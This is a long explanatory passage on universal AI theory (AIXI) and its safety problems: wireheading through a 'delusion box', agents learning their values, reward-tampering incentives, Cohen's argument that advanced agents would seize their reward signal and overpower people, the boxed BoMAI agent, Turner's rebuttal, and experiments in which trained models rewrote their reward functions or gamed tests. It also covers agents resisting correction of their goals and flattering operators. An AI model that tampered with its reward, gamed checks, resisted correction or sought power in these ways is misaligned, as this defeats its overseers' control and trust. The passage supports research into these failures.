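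Universal AI supports only part of this argument. It defines a level of performance far above human performance and gives some reason to think that prediction combined with planning could achieve much of it, but it does not show how much computing power a given level requires. Genewein and colleagues acknowledged that simple approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing resources for small improvements, and that universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They called their case for reaching ASI with current methods neither complete nor conclusive, and listed continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

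The Legg–Hutter scale also depends on a reference machine. AIXI is at the top of the scale for its own machine, but on the scales for some other machines, an agent that does nothing can come close to the top. A system could therefore move up one Legg–Hutter scale while moving down another. Genewein and colleagues said they were not using the score literally and accepted that the choice of machine might matter in practice. They suggested training a predictor on data from as many interesting sources as possible. The developers' choice of data would then largely take the place of the theory's choice of machine.

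## Would a reward maximizer seize its reward signal?

Changing the reference machine or making an agent explore more can help it collect reward, but neither ensures that the reward matches what its designers wanted. Dai warned in 2002 that an agent like AIXI would exploit whatever evaluated it, while Hutter thought in 2005 that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward. Neither had a model for working out the answer. Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech provided one in 2011.

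### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a "delusion box", which runs every percept through a program before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step. If the agent chooses a program that sets every reward to 1, it receives 1 from then on, whatever happens in the inner environment. The box stands for anything within an agent's reach that could alter its inputs, such as the hardware that delivers its reward.

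Ring and Orseau considered four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Yes, to report a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those percepts directly |
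| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently, because it learns little from its own program's output |

The reward-seeking agent compares using the box with leaving it alone. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where r is the average reward for honest behaviour in a world with a box, and 1 is the maximum reward, used here for every world without one. Using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), so with r = 0.6 the agent uses the box by the time P passes about 0.71.

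The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to use the box, because its utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose it could reach its goal honestly in 10 steps, and the box could produce convincing percepts in 3. The honest plan is worth 2^(−10) and the box is worth P × 2^(−3), so the agent uses the box if P is above 2^(−7), which is less than 1 percent.

These results depend on the agent having found the box. Ring and Orseau assumed that it had already explored enough to consider a box likely. AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never explore that much, because it would expect to be punished for experimenting.

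Ring and Orseau presented most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard likewise noted that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about the reward-seeking agent is still hard to dispute, since it needs little more than the comparison above. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker. Ring and Orseau made it for an idealized agent that already knows the true environment, and only expected the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard also pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument works if the box's programs can't generate random percepts. If they can, an agent that values surprise might be satisfied with an endless series of them.

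Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent can avoid deceiving itself and still be dangerous or useless to people. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to cure a patient if it would learn more by watching the disease progress.

### Testing the comparison with drugs

Hutter had compared a self-rewarding agent to a drug user, and thought the long-term damage would deter it. Ring and Orseau made the same comparison, but noted that their reward-seeking agent only needs to overwrite one number in each percept. It can still reason and receive information about the world, so it can look after itself. They argued that in a version of the model where the environment can also change the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent behaves, under certain conditions, exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.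 The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like human addicts, because they have to replace their observations, which blinds them to their surroundings.

If tampering does no damage, the remaining deterrent is that the attempt might fail. The calculation is similar to the earlier one for the agent that obeyed its teachers. If tampering yields 1 per step when it succeeds and 0 forever when it fails, the agent tampers once its chance of success, p, exceeds the average reward per step for honest work. If honest work yields 0.6 per step, the threshold is 0.6, however many steps remain. The threshold in Ring and Orseau's model is higher, at 0.71, because honest work there can yield 1 in worlds without a box, whereas here it always yields 0.6.

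The threshold changes with the pay and the penalty:

| Reward for honest work | Result of a failed attempt | Agent tampers if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 per step | No reward ever again | 0.6 |
| 0.95 per step | No reward ever again | 0.95 |
| 0.6 per step, with 1,000 steps left | One step without reward, then back to work | about 0.0015 |

Hutter was therefore right that AIXI might leave its reward signal alone. But it would do so because of the risk, and its calculation doesn't include the purpose of the work. A person who refuses heroin may also want to finish a novel or raise a child, and would still want these things even if a perfectly safe drug existed.

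Waiting can also be the best plan. Suppose 1,000 steps are left, and p is 0.5 now but will be 0.9 after 100 steps because the agent is still learning how its hardware works. Tampering immediately gives an expected reward of 500, working throughout gives 600, and working for 100 steps before tampering gives 60 + 0.9 × 900 = 870.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a program that lets people watch small versions of universal agents, includes a demonstration in which wireheading brings far more reward than following the rules. This makes the logic easy to see, but the opportunity to wirehead was built in deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show how readily an agent would find one elsewhere.

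### Learning what to value

Dai had proposed giving the agent objectives about the world itself. In 2011, Daniel Dewey suggested one way to do this, which was to let the agent learn its utility function. His agent starts with a range of possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities as its history grows. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent considers every possible future history, scores each one by the utility functions that would then seem likely, and takes the action with the highest expected score. A reward can serve as evidence about what people want without being what the agent maximizes.

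The weakness is in the words "would then seem likely". Suppose a delivery drone assigns a probability of 0.7 to its owner wanting a sandwich at home and 0.3 to the owner wanting it at the office. Delivery to the home always succeeds, but delivery to the office succeeds half the time. If the drone asks the owner, its expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. It could instead ask a flatmate who says "home" regardless of what the owner wants. If the drone's updating rule accepts any answer, asking the flatmate will make it certain that home is right and raise its expected score to 1, so it asks the flatmate.

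Stuart Armstrong called this "motivated value selection". In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), he worked out when it arises for certain kinds of agents and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, which he later wrote with Jan Leike, Orseau and Legg, studies an agent that must learn its reward function and maximize it at the same time, within a single lifetime.

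The drone behaves better if it treats the owner's wish as a fact that no answer can change. The flatmate says "home" whatever the owner wants, so that answer provides no evidence, and the drone expects only 0.7 from following it. Asking the owner is still worth 0.85. But this works only if designers can specify the fact that the answers are evidence about. "What the owner wants" is easy to write in English but very hard to define for a machine that starts with every computable hypothesis.

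Tom Everitt and Hutter tried a different rule in 2016. In their model, the agent uses the rewards it receives to learn a person's true utility function. The person sends rewards that reflect the actual state of the world, but the agent can distort them on the way. Learning from rewards doesn't by itself prevent wireheading, since an agent that covers its sensor and then receives a 1 may conclude that the person values covered sensors. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent take an action only if two predictions of the action's reward agree, one based on the agent's knowledge of how the world works and the other on its beliefs about what the person values.

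Suppose the agent is certain that covering the sensor will produce a reward of 1, but thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that people value this state so highly. The two predictions disagree, so the rule forbids covering the sensor. This approach has the advantage that designers don't have to list the forbidden tricks, but they must give the agent sensible initial beliefs about which states people value. If it starts out believing that people probably value covered sensors highly, the rule won't stop it from covering the sensor.

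### Scoring the world instead of the percepts

Hibbard's solution was to have the agent learn a model of the world from its interactions, then compute utility from the model's internal state. Suppose a cleaning robot could put a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. Its percepts would show a clean floor, but an accurate model would contain a dirty floor, a camera and a photograph. The robot would gain nothing by fooling its camera, because its utility depends on the floor in the model.

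This works only if the model is accurate, as Hibbard acknowledged in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He argued that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair answer to the concern about accuracy, but the designers also have to find the floor in a model that the agent built itself, the difficulty Dai pointed out in 2002.

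Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* proposed a change to AIXI's formula in 2012. Another writer had already replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Mennen objected that this still covers only what the agent can see, so the agent would hack its input channel to see good things. He wanted the utility function to score the program that produces the observations. Such a function can rate a program that computes a whole town above one that computes only pictures of it, even if both give the agent the same observations.

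Mennen's proposal lets designers put the right goal into the formula, but they still have to write that goal down. Mennen's rule has to identify the town and its people in every program in AIXI's mixture, whereas Hibbard had to deal with only one learned model.

Everitt returned to the problem with Ramana Kumar and Hutter in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They considered an agent that could rewrite the function that calculates its reward, and recommended a principle called "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

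Suppose a factory robot gets a reward of 1 for each part it assembles, and can assemble 60 parts in 100 steps. It could also rewrite its reward function to give 1 at every step. An ordinary reward maximizer compares 60 with 100 and rewrites the function. An agent that follows the principle counts assembled parts in both plans, so it compares 60 with 0 and keeps working. Everitt and colleagues checked such designs using diagrams with arrows that show what influences what. From these diagrams, they could tell whether an agent has a reason to affect a particular part of the system.

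The principle protects the function even if the function is wrong. If the robot counts parts with a camera, it may still gain by showing the camera a picture of parts. It may also resist its designers. If they realize they should have rewarded safe assembly and try to correct the function, the robot will judge the correction by its current function, under which slower, safer work scores lower.

### AIXI with any continuous utility function

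Hutter returned to utility functions with Cole Wyeth in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with almost any function of the agent's complete history. Wyeth and Hutter gave safety as one reason, since AIXI's drive for reward might lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose.

The utility function must be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Roughly, this means that events in the very distant future can change a history's score only slightly. Without this condition, an agent may always gain by waiting one more step, as in Hutter's example of an agent with an infinite horizon that never collects any reward.

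Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to score a history that stops. Some programs in AIXI's mixture produce ten percepts and then loop forever, and no general method can remove them in advance. Researchers usually interpret the missing percepts as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter suggested interpreting them instead as ignorance about what comes next, and judging each plan by the worst continuation still possible.

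Their example shows how much can depend on this choice. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The first reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on.

| Plan | If silence means death | If silence means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

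If silence means death, the agent gets no reward after it, so action 1 is better. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at each step, the smallest this environment allows, so action 2 is better. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the two methods always agree when 0 is the smallest possible reward. They also showed that scoring by the worst continuation has the advantage that a computer can approximate the resulting values from below.

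Their utility functions still score only actions and percepts, which limits how well they can prevent wireheading. If a utility function counts the clean floors in a camera's image, the agent can get full marks by putting a photograph of clean floors in front of the camera. Because the function can also score actions, a designer could penalize that one, but would have to know in advance which actions amount to tampering. In an unknown environment, this is part of what the agent has to discover.

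### Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would interfere

AIXI's formula explicitly defines its goal as the number in the percept. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that designers can't rely on another kind of agent to treat that number as a message about something else. Suppose that people send an agent a large reward because they like the state of the world, and leave the agent to work out what pleased them. The agent may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent. No observation can refute this, because a reward was also sent every time people were pleased and said so.

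The argument rests on six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do. It will therefore consider both the hypothesis that its goal is what people intended and the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. If the difference between the two hypotheses matters enough, it will run a test.
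3. It does not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis about the physical signal.
4. The test is cheap. For example, the agent could change the number on its way to the sensor once and see what happens.
5. If nobody can give a theoretical reason why the agent could not take control of the signal, then some sequence of actions probably achieves it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including the people who would try to stop it.

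The earlier calculation shows how much the fourth premise matters. If honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, a failed test loses one step's reward, and 1,000 steps remain, then the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the physical-signal hypothesis a probability above 0.0015. The third premise therefore requires only that the agent give this hypothesis a small probability.

Cohen has conceded that the third premise could fail for some agents. A program that has only seen chess positions can explain its rewards with a simple hypothesis in which the world is a chessboard and winning produces reward. The rival hypothesis takes far more bits to describe because it includes the Earth, a computer, and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that works in the real world needs most of that description anyway, so the rival hypothesis requires far fewer extra bits. Cohen expects the most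 useful agents to be ones that work in the real world.

The fifth premise seems to me the weakest when it is stated for every setting, because it treats our failure to find an obstacle as evidence that there is none.

The premise is more plausible for an agent with an internet connection and years to plan than for one that can only print text in a locked room.

Cohen and his co-authors also discussed ways to avoid the conclusion, several of which make a premise fail. An agent that mostly imitates people need not act on a rational comparison of benefits and drawbacks, so the second premise may not apply to it. Cohen worries that such an agent could not become much more capable than the people it imitates. An agent that counts only the next few rewards has little to gain from a test, which undermines the fourth premise.

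The six premises lead to an agent that controls its reward. The claim that it would kill people also requires that the agent can always make its reward a little safer by using more of the world's resources. This step is plausible for a long-term maximizer, because a 0.9999 probability of keeping the reward is better than a 0.999 probability. The argument would be weaker for an agent with some reason to stop at "safe enough".

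### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen and his colleagues had already described BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"), an agent designed to have no use for power over the outside world. The agent and a human operator work together in a sealed room. Time is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. If the door opens, the episode ends and the agent gets no more reward for it.

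Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator's rewards average 0.6. An agent with a long horizon might persuade the operator to leave at step 50 and release a program that will later seize the reward system. If BoMAI did this, it would lose the rewards for steps 51 to 100, worth about 30, and would count nothing the program achieved afterwards, so it has no reason to try. Unlike an agent that discounts rewards very steeply over the next few seconds, BoMAI can still carry out any task that fits into one episode.

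The agent has to learn that an open door means no more reward, and the proof that it learns this relies on assumptions. Many hypotheses fit everything that happens inside the room. In one, the reward is whatever the operator enters. In another, it depends on some outside event that has always matched the operator's entries so far. An agent that believed the second hypothesis would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and his colleagues gave BoMAI a prior that penalizes hypotheses for using a lot of memory, and assumed that an accurate hypothesis of the second kind needs more memory than the true one. They also assumed that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers.

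Given these assumptions, they proved that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit and performs at least at a human level. A person guides its exploration, but less often as it learns. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and claims that nobody had proved the same of any other single algorithm.

The guarantee covers only the long run. The 2021 paper gives informal reasons for optimism about the period before then, but acknowledges that a well-informed plan for the outside world could make an agent dangerous. The guarantee also covers ambition but not honesty, so BoMAI may still flatter or mislead the operator if this earns a higher reward before the episode ends, and the operator will eventually leave the room with its advice. Like AIXI, BoMAI is too computationally demanding to run. Cohen expects that few developers would build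 such a room unless a law required it, because they would have to confine the operator and install many devices to end the episode if anything threatened the room's seal.

### Turner's objection: training by reward may not produce a reward seeker

All these models start with an agent that maximizes something by design. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that this assumption is wrong for systems that developers train with rewards. He accepted that AIXI would kill its operators and then wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. But he denied that this matters in practice, because he saw no evidence that real training methods produce systems increasingly like AIXI.

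Turner argues that a reward during training makes a neural network more likely to repeat what it just did in similar situations. Suppose a person rewards a robot each time it puts trash in a can. After a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the robot's network, and the probability of picking up a bottle might rise from 0.30 to 0.35. If the robot has never pressed the reward button itself, training has had no opportunity to strengthen that action. AIXI would use its hypotheses to calculate the value of pressing the button, even if it had never pressed it. The robot has learned to put trash in cans, and it may not do any such calculation.

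A more intelligent robot might work out what the button does, but Turner thought it would usually still leave the button alone. If it already cares about putting trash away, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so less trash would end up in cans. He recommended keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand this.

Turner also addressed the reply that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce reward seekers. He pointed out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people do not make this their main goal. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that regularly comes with reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a red door, training favours "get reward", "reach the door" and "go to red things" equally.

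Cohen replied that some tasks require a system to think about reward. Suppose developers keep putting a system into new video games and let it play each one 50 times. In the first few rounds, a successful system has to form and test theories about what earns points. Cohen saw no real difference between this and deliberately seeking reward. The system might want points for some deeper reason, but if it pursues them competently, that reason doesn't change what it will do. This argument is persuasive for systems that must learn a new goal from rewards as they go, but less so for a system that developers train on one kind of task and then stop training.

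In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to training methods in which the system adjusts its behaviour directly, without learning a model of the world. Critics have argued that this leaves out many of the systems people worry about. If a system plans by searching for actions that score well on a reward function, it is reasonable to say that it optimizes reward.

Turner later gave up one of his arguments as well. In 2022 he had reasoned that a system would acquire other goals long before it learned what a reward was. But a language model learns about rewards, and about AIs that pursue them, from text it is trained on before reward training begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start, and training could strengthen them. He now considers reward seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it unprompted.

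### What trained models have done

Language models trained with rewards find shortcuts. A model asked to write a program may store the expected test answers, producing a program that passes the tests but is useless. Many researchers call this "reward hacking", a term that also covers taking control of the reward itself. Turner insists on separating the two, because a model that stores the expected answers has found an unintended way to do its task, while one that rewrites the scoring system is trying to change the reward signal. The distinction makes no difference to AIXI, which takes whichever route it expects to yield more reward.

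In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tested the second kind of behaviour. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view, and an agent like AIXI would have edited the function far more often once it understood that it could. Still, the model sometimes edited the function even though the earlier tasks had not trained it to do so.

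A more recent experiment suggests that even ordinary cheating does not follow automatically from training with rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspected that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. When they instead trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

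This fits Turner's claim that training builds particular habits, which may or may not extend to new situations. An agent that calculated expected reward would use an exploit wherever it recognized one. But the outcome varied between model families, so a reassuring finding about one is weak evidence about another. The experiment also concerns exploits in coding problems, and a model could learn all 26 without trying to control how people reward it.

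A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may want the reward for its own sake, or may be using "reward" to mean success. Turner has proposed a more direct test in which a model must choose between completing a task without reward and getting a reward without completing the task. He would accept that he was wrong if a model with ordinary training, and no instruction to maximize reward, chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across many kinds of task and also tried to influence the reward signal.

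## An agent defined as outside its environment

The delusion box lets an agent alter its own percepts. A real agent's program and memory could also be altered, because they would sit on hardware exposed to heat, cosmic rays and engineers. AIXI's definition has no way to express such changes.

In Hutter's formula, each hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and puts out percepts. The sums and maxima that choose the actions are not part of any of these programs. A program may describe a fire, a falling anvil or a robot with a computer in its chest, and these can change what the agent sees but not how it calculates. The formula also fills in every later step with the best available action, so AIXI plans as if the same flawless calculation will make all its later choices.

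Critics call the separation between agent and environment the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them.

### Three separate problems

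Arguments about the boundary often run three problems together:

- AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses. They are all computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. AIXItl is computable, but it is too slow to fit within the limits it sets for the programs it considers.
- Nothing that AIXI models can alter its computation. It can predict that a magnet will slow its arm, but not that a magnet will make it reason badly.
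- AIXI supposedly has no hypothesis on which its percepts stop.

Making an agent computable solves only part of this problem. The agent that learned Pac-Man in 2009 runs on an ordinary computer, but like AIXI, it plans as if nothing could happen to that computer.

AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts and loop forever, so the claim about percepts is wrong as stated. Such a program never produces a full sequence of percepts up to AIXI's last step, so a plan that causes the percepts to stop earns no reward under that program. The dispute is over how much weight these programs get and whether AIXI would connect the loss of percepts with damage to its hardware.

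### The anvil

In a blog comment from the late 2000s, Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads to test a hypothesis that doing so brings reward. He argued that they couldn't represent the possibility of an outside event changing their own computation.

Whether AIXI would do this depends on the lengths of the programs that encode a few of its hypotheses. Suppose a robot running AIXI has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 0.6 per step. Its most likely hypothesis is that dropping an anvil on its own case changes nothing. On a less likely one, the anvil ends its percepts, and it would lose 600 in reward. On another, the anvil raises its reward to 1 per step, and it would gain 400. If the programs for these two unlikely hypotheses have the same length, the possible loss outweighs the possible gain and the robot leaves the anvil alone. But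 if the program in which the percepts end is one bit longer, it gets half the weight of the other, so the loss counts as 300 against a gain of 400 and the robot drops the anvil.

So AIXI could avoid the anvil without being sure that the anvil would end its experience, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. Cole Wyeth has pointed out that nobody has proved AIXI would destroy itself. There is also no proof that it would learn to protect itself.

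In the same comment, Yudkowsky said that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent can always recover from its losses. Some of Hutter's optimality theorems need an assumption of this kind, but the definition of AIXI doesn't include it. AIXI's hypotheses include environments with a state like Hutter's "hell", which no action can escape.

### Can rewards teach AIXI to fear death?

Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the criticism in a series of essays in 2013 and 2014. His main complaint was that AIXI can't represent itself as one physical thing among others. A person who sees someone else take a drug, or die, can infer that the same thing could happen to them, because they are a similar being. AIXI can predict other brains very well, but none of its hypotheses describe AIXI itself as being like them.

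*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender. The defender first suggests training AIXI with rewards. The robot's operators would lower its reward a little as it lifts the anvil or approaches a volcano. The critic answers that some dangers give no warning. Operators could punish a robot for going near any cliff, but not if its job is to rescue climbers. The robot would also learn what its operators consider dangerous, which isn't always what is dangerous. And it would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it might test what happens near the cliff when nobody is there.

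Next, the defender suggests hypotheses with a special "death" output, or programs that halt. In *The Problem with AIXI*, the critic replies that for any program that reproduces the agent's past and then halts, there is a shorter one that reproduces the same past and continues. The defender points out that a sequence like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 makes a continuation of 2, 0, 0, 0 quite likely. The critic agrees, but doubts that a robot's experiences just before it steps off a cliff would decline so regularly, and notes that every run of bad rewards in the robot's past has eventually ended.

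This is a good reason to think that AIXI would underrate death. It doesn't settle what AIXI would do, because a hypothesis doesn't have to be the shortest to change a decision. In the anvil example, the robot assigns most of the probability to the anvil doing nothing, but its choice depends entirely on the two less likely hypotheses.

One of Bensinger's readers proposed a case that is harder for the critic to answer. Suppose that AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. If someone destroys one machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn that losing a machine reduces its reward, and generalize to losing all of them. Other readers noted that children would also accidentally kill themselves if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger accepted that an agent may start out ignorant of death, but asked whether AIXI would ever overcome that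 ignorance.

### Games that AIXItl loses without being harmed

In 2014 Nate Soares described two games in which an agent loses reward because of the boundary between it and its environment, even though nothing threatens to destroy the agent. In the first, a robot carries cargo worth $1 and another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it first inspects the other robot's memory and finds, in a fixed format, a program that will certainly drop the $1 cargo on the next step and do nothing else in the meantime.

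A short program written for this game arranges its memory as required and collects the $100. A robot running AIXItl can never collect it, however many times it plays, because AIXItl chooses only the robot's next movement and has no control over the rest of the memory, where its own program is running.

Soares's second game replaces the inspection with a thermometer. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up its processor. Omega therefore defects whenever the robot gets hot, and then each player gets 1. A sensible robot skips the calculation, stays cool, and gets 2. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, so it is always hot and always gets 1.

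Connecting AIXItl's output to its own memory doesn't solve the first game, because AIXItl would probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned the rules. One reader suggested a wrapper instead. The robot stores a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl outputs, and then restores the backup. AIXItl's action is now a whole program, and it can learn to output the one Omega requires. But AIXItl has no information about the backup, so it can't protect it. The wrapper also doesn't help in the second game, because AIXItl still heats up the processor.

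Soares concluded that AIXItl is not better than every other agent with the same limits when they all have to run inside the world. Like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, this result counts against Hutter's broad claim for AIXItl but not against his theorem.

### What an agent like AIXI could learn about its hardware

AIXI's defenders reply that its hypotheses include detailed physical simulations, which can contain the robot. One such program could simulate the whole laboratory and feed AIXI's actions into the simulated robot's motors. If an anvil crushes the simulated robot, the motors stop responding and the camera goes dark. The program then correctly predicts no more reward, whatever AIXI "chooses" afterwards. AIXI would be wrong to plan for those later choices, but the mistake would not reduce its reward.

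The mistake loses a lot of reward when the damage leaves the robot running. Suppose a cosmic ray will corrupt the robot's memory, so that its choices earn 0.3 per step instead of 0.6 for the remaining 500 steps. A shield would use up 1 unit of reward but prevent a loss of 150. AIXI's formula assumes perfect choices for those 500 steps with or without the shield, so AIXI calculates no benefit from the shield and rejects it. Soares said much the same about AIXItl, which might notice that its memory chips mirror its reasoning but would not pay a penny to protect them. For the same reason, it would assign no value to a faster processor that let it choose better.

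According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. One argument for this view is that many people have believed in an immaterial soul, and most of them functioned normally. Critics answered that people also feel pain, and that those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth replied that engineers can give a robot the equivalent of pain by lowering its reward when its sensors detect damage. That would prevent many accidents, though not the sudden ones that Bensinger's critic described.

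Wyeth has also proposed a change to AIXI to handle tampering. Suppose engineers put an electrode in the robot's computer, and whenever AIXI chooses "left", the arm moves right. The natural way to extend AIXI to this case is to record "right" as its action, as if a friend had briefly grabbed the controller. The record then looks normal, because the action "right" did move the arm right.

Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at each step. When it calculates that it chose "left" but sees on camera that the arm went right, it can learn that the electrode changes the effect of its choices.

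Wyeth proved that if something in the world tampers with this version's actions, it receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untouched AIXI in a world with the tampering built in. If a computer could simulate both the world and the tampering, the combination is among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about it. Wyeth argues, without a formal proof, that after some harmless tampering the agent would expect an anvil to interfere with its actions permanently. It would then have a reason to avoid anvils and to pay for the shield.

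This is the best answer so far to the objection that AIXI can't learn about damage to itself. It covers damage that alters the agent's choices after it makes them, but assumes that the agent still recalculates its past choices perfectly. A real machine with a corrupted memory might recalculate them incorrectly.

### Scoring an agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring changed the definition. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) proposed what they called the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate device with unlimited computing power still ran the code. Then they removed the device, so the environment also runs the code.

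In the final version, πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step t, and its value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, but this one has none, because after the start the laws of the world determine everything the agent does. The only choice is the starting program, which in practice the agent's programmers choose. The best agent is the program of at most l bits with the highest value.

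Orseau and Ring illustrated this with the Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells, and it scores 1 for each step that a pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose a bare heart lasts 20 steps on average, and one with a wall around it lasts 200. The measure ranks the walled design higher, even if no part of that design represents gliders, hearts or the design itself. With enough cells, the best design might have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

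This definition allows for damage, death and limited computing power from the outset. It also doesn't require an account of how an agent can model itself, since it scores each starting program by what happens to it. But it doesn't explain how to find a good program. Orseau and Ring admitted that we know too little about ρ, which represents the universe we live in. They also noted that once the environment can contain the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments. For any agent, some environment gives that agent no reward and all others the maximum. Wyeth and Hutter think that the model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

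### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI considers as models of its environment stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it gives to its next percept can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.7 to one percept and 0.2 to the only other possible one, 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions.

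"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that AIXI behaves as if death were a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. This value follows from how AIXI adds up its expected rewards, not from a designer's choice, and it stays at 0 even if the designer changes every other reward.

As a result, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent chooses to live. Suppose an agent knows its environment has ten steps left, earns 0.6 per step while it lives, and can end its life at once. Living is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so it lives. Then the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Normally this would make no difference, because it lowers the value of every plan by the same amount. But here living is now worth −4, at −0.4 per step, while death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

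Martin and colleagues proved both halves of this for an agent that knows the true probabilities. If no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can. They tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device, because the agent would have a motive to destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end its life is a hard design problem.

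AIXI doesn't know the true probabilities and can badly underestimate its risk of death. Suppose that every step carries a 10 percent risk of death. AIXI compares this hypothesis with one that predicts the same percepts but no risk. Each time it survives, it multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. If the odds start out even, the risky hypothesis has about 11 percent of the pair's combined weight after 20 steps, and less than 0.003 percent after 100. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risk, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

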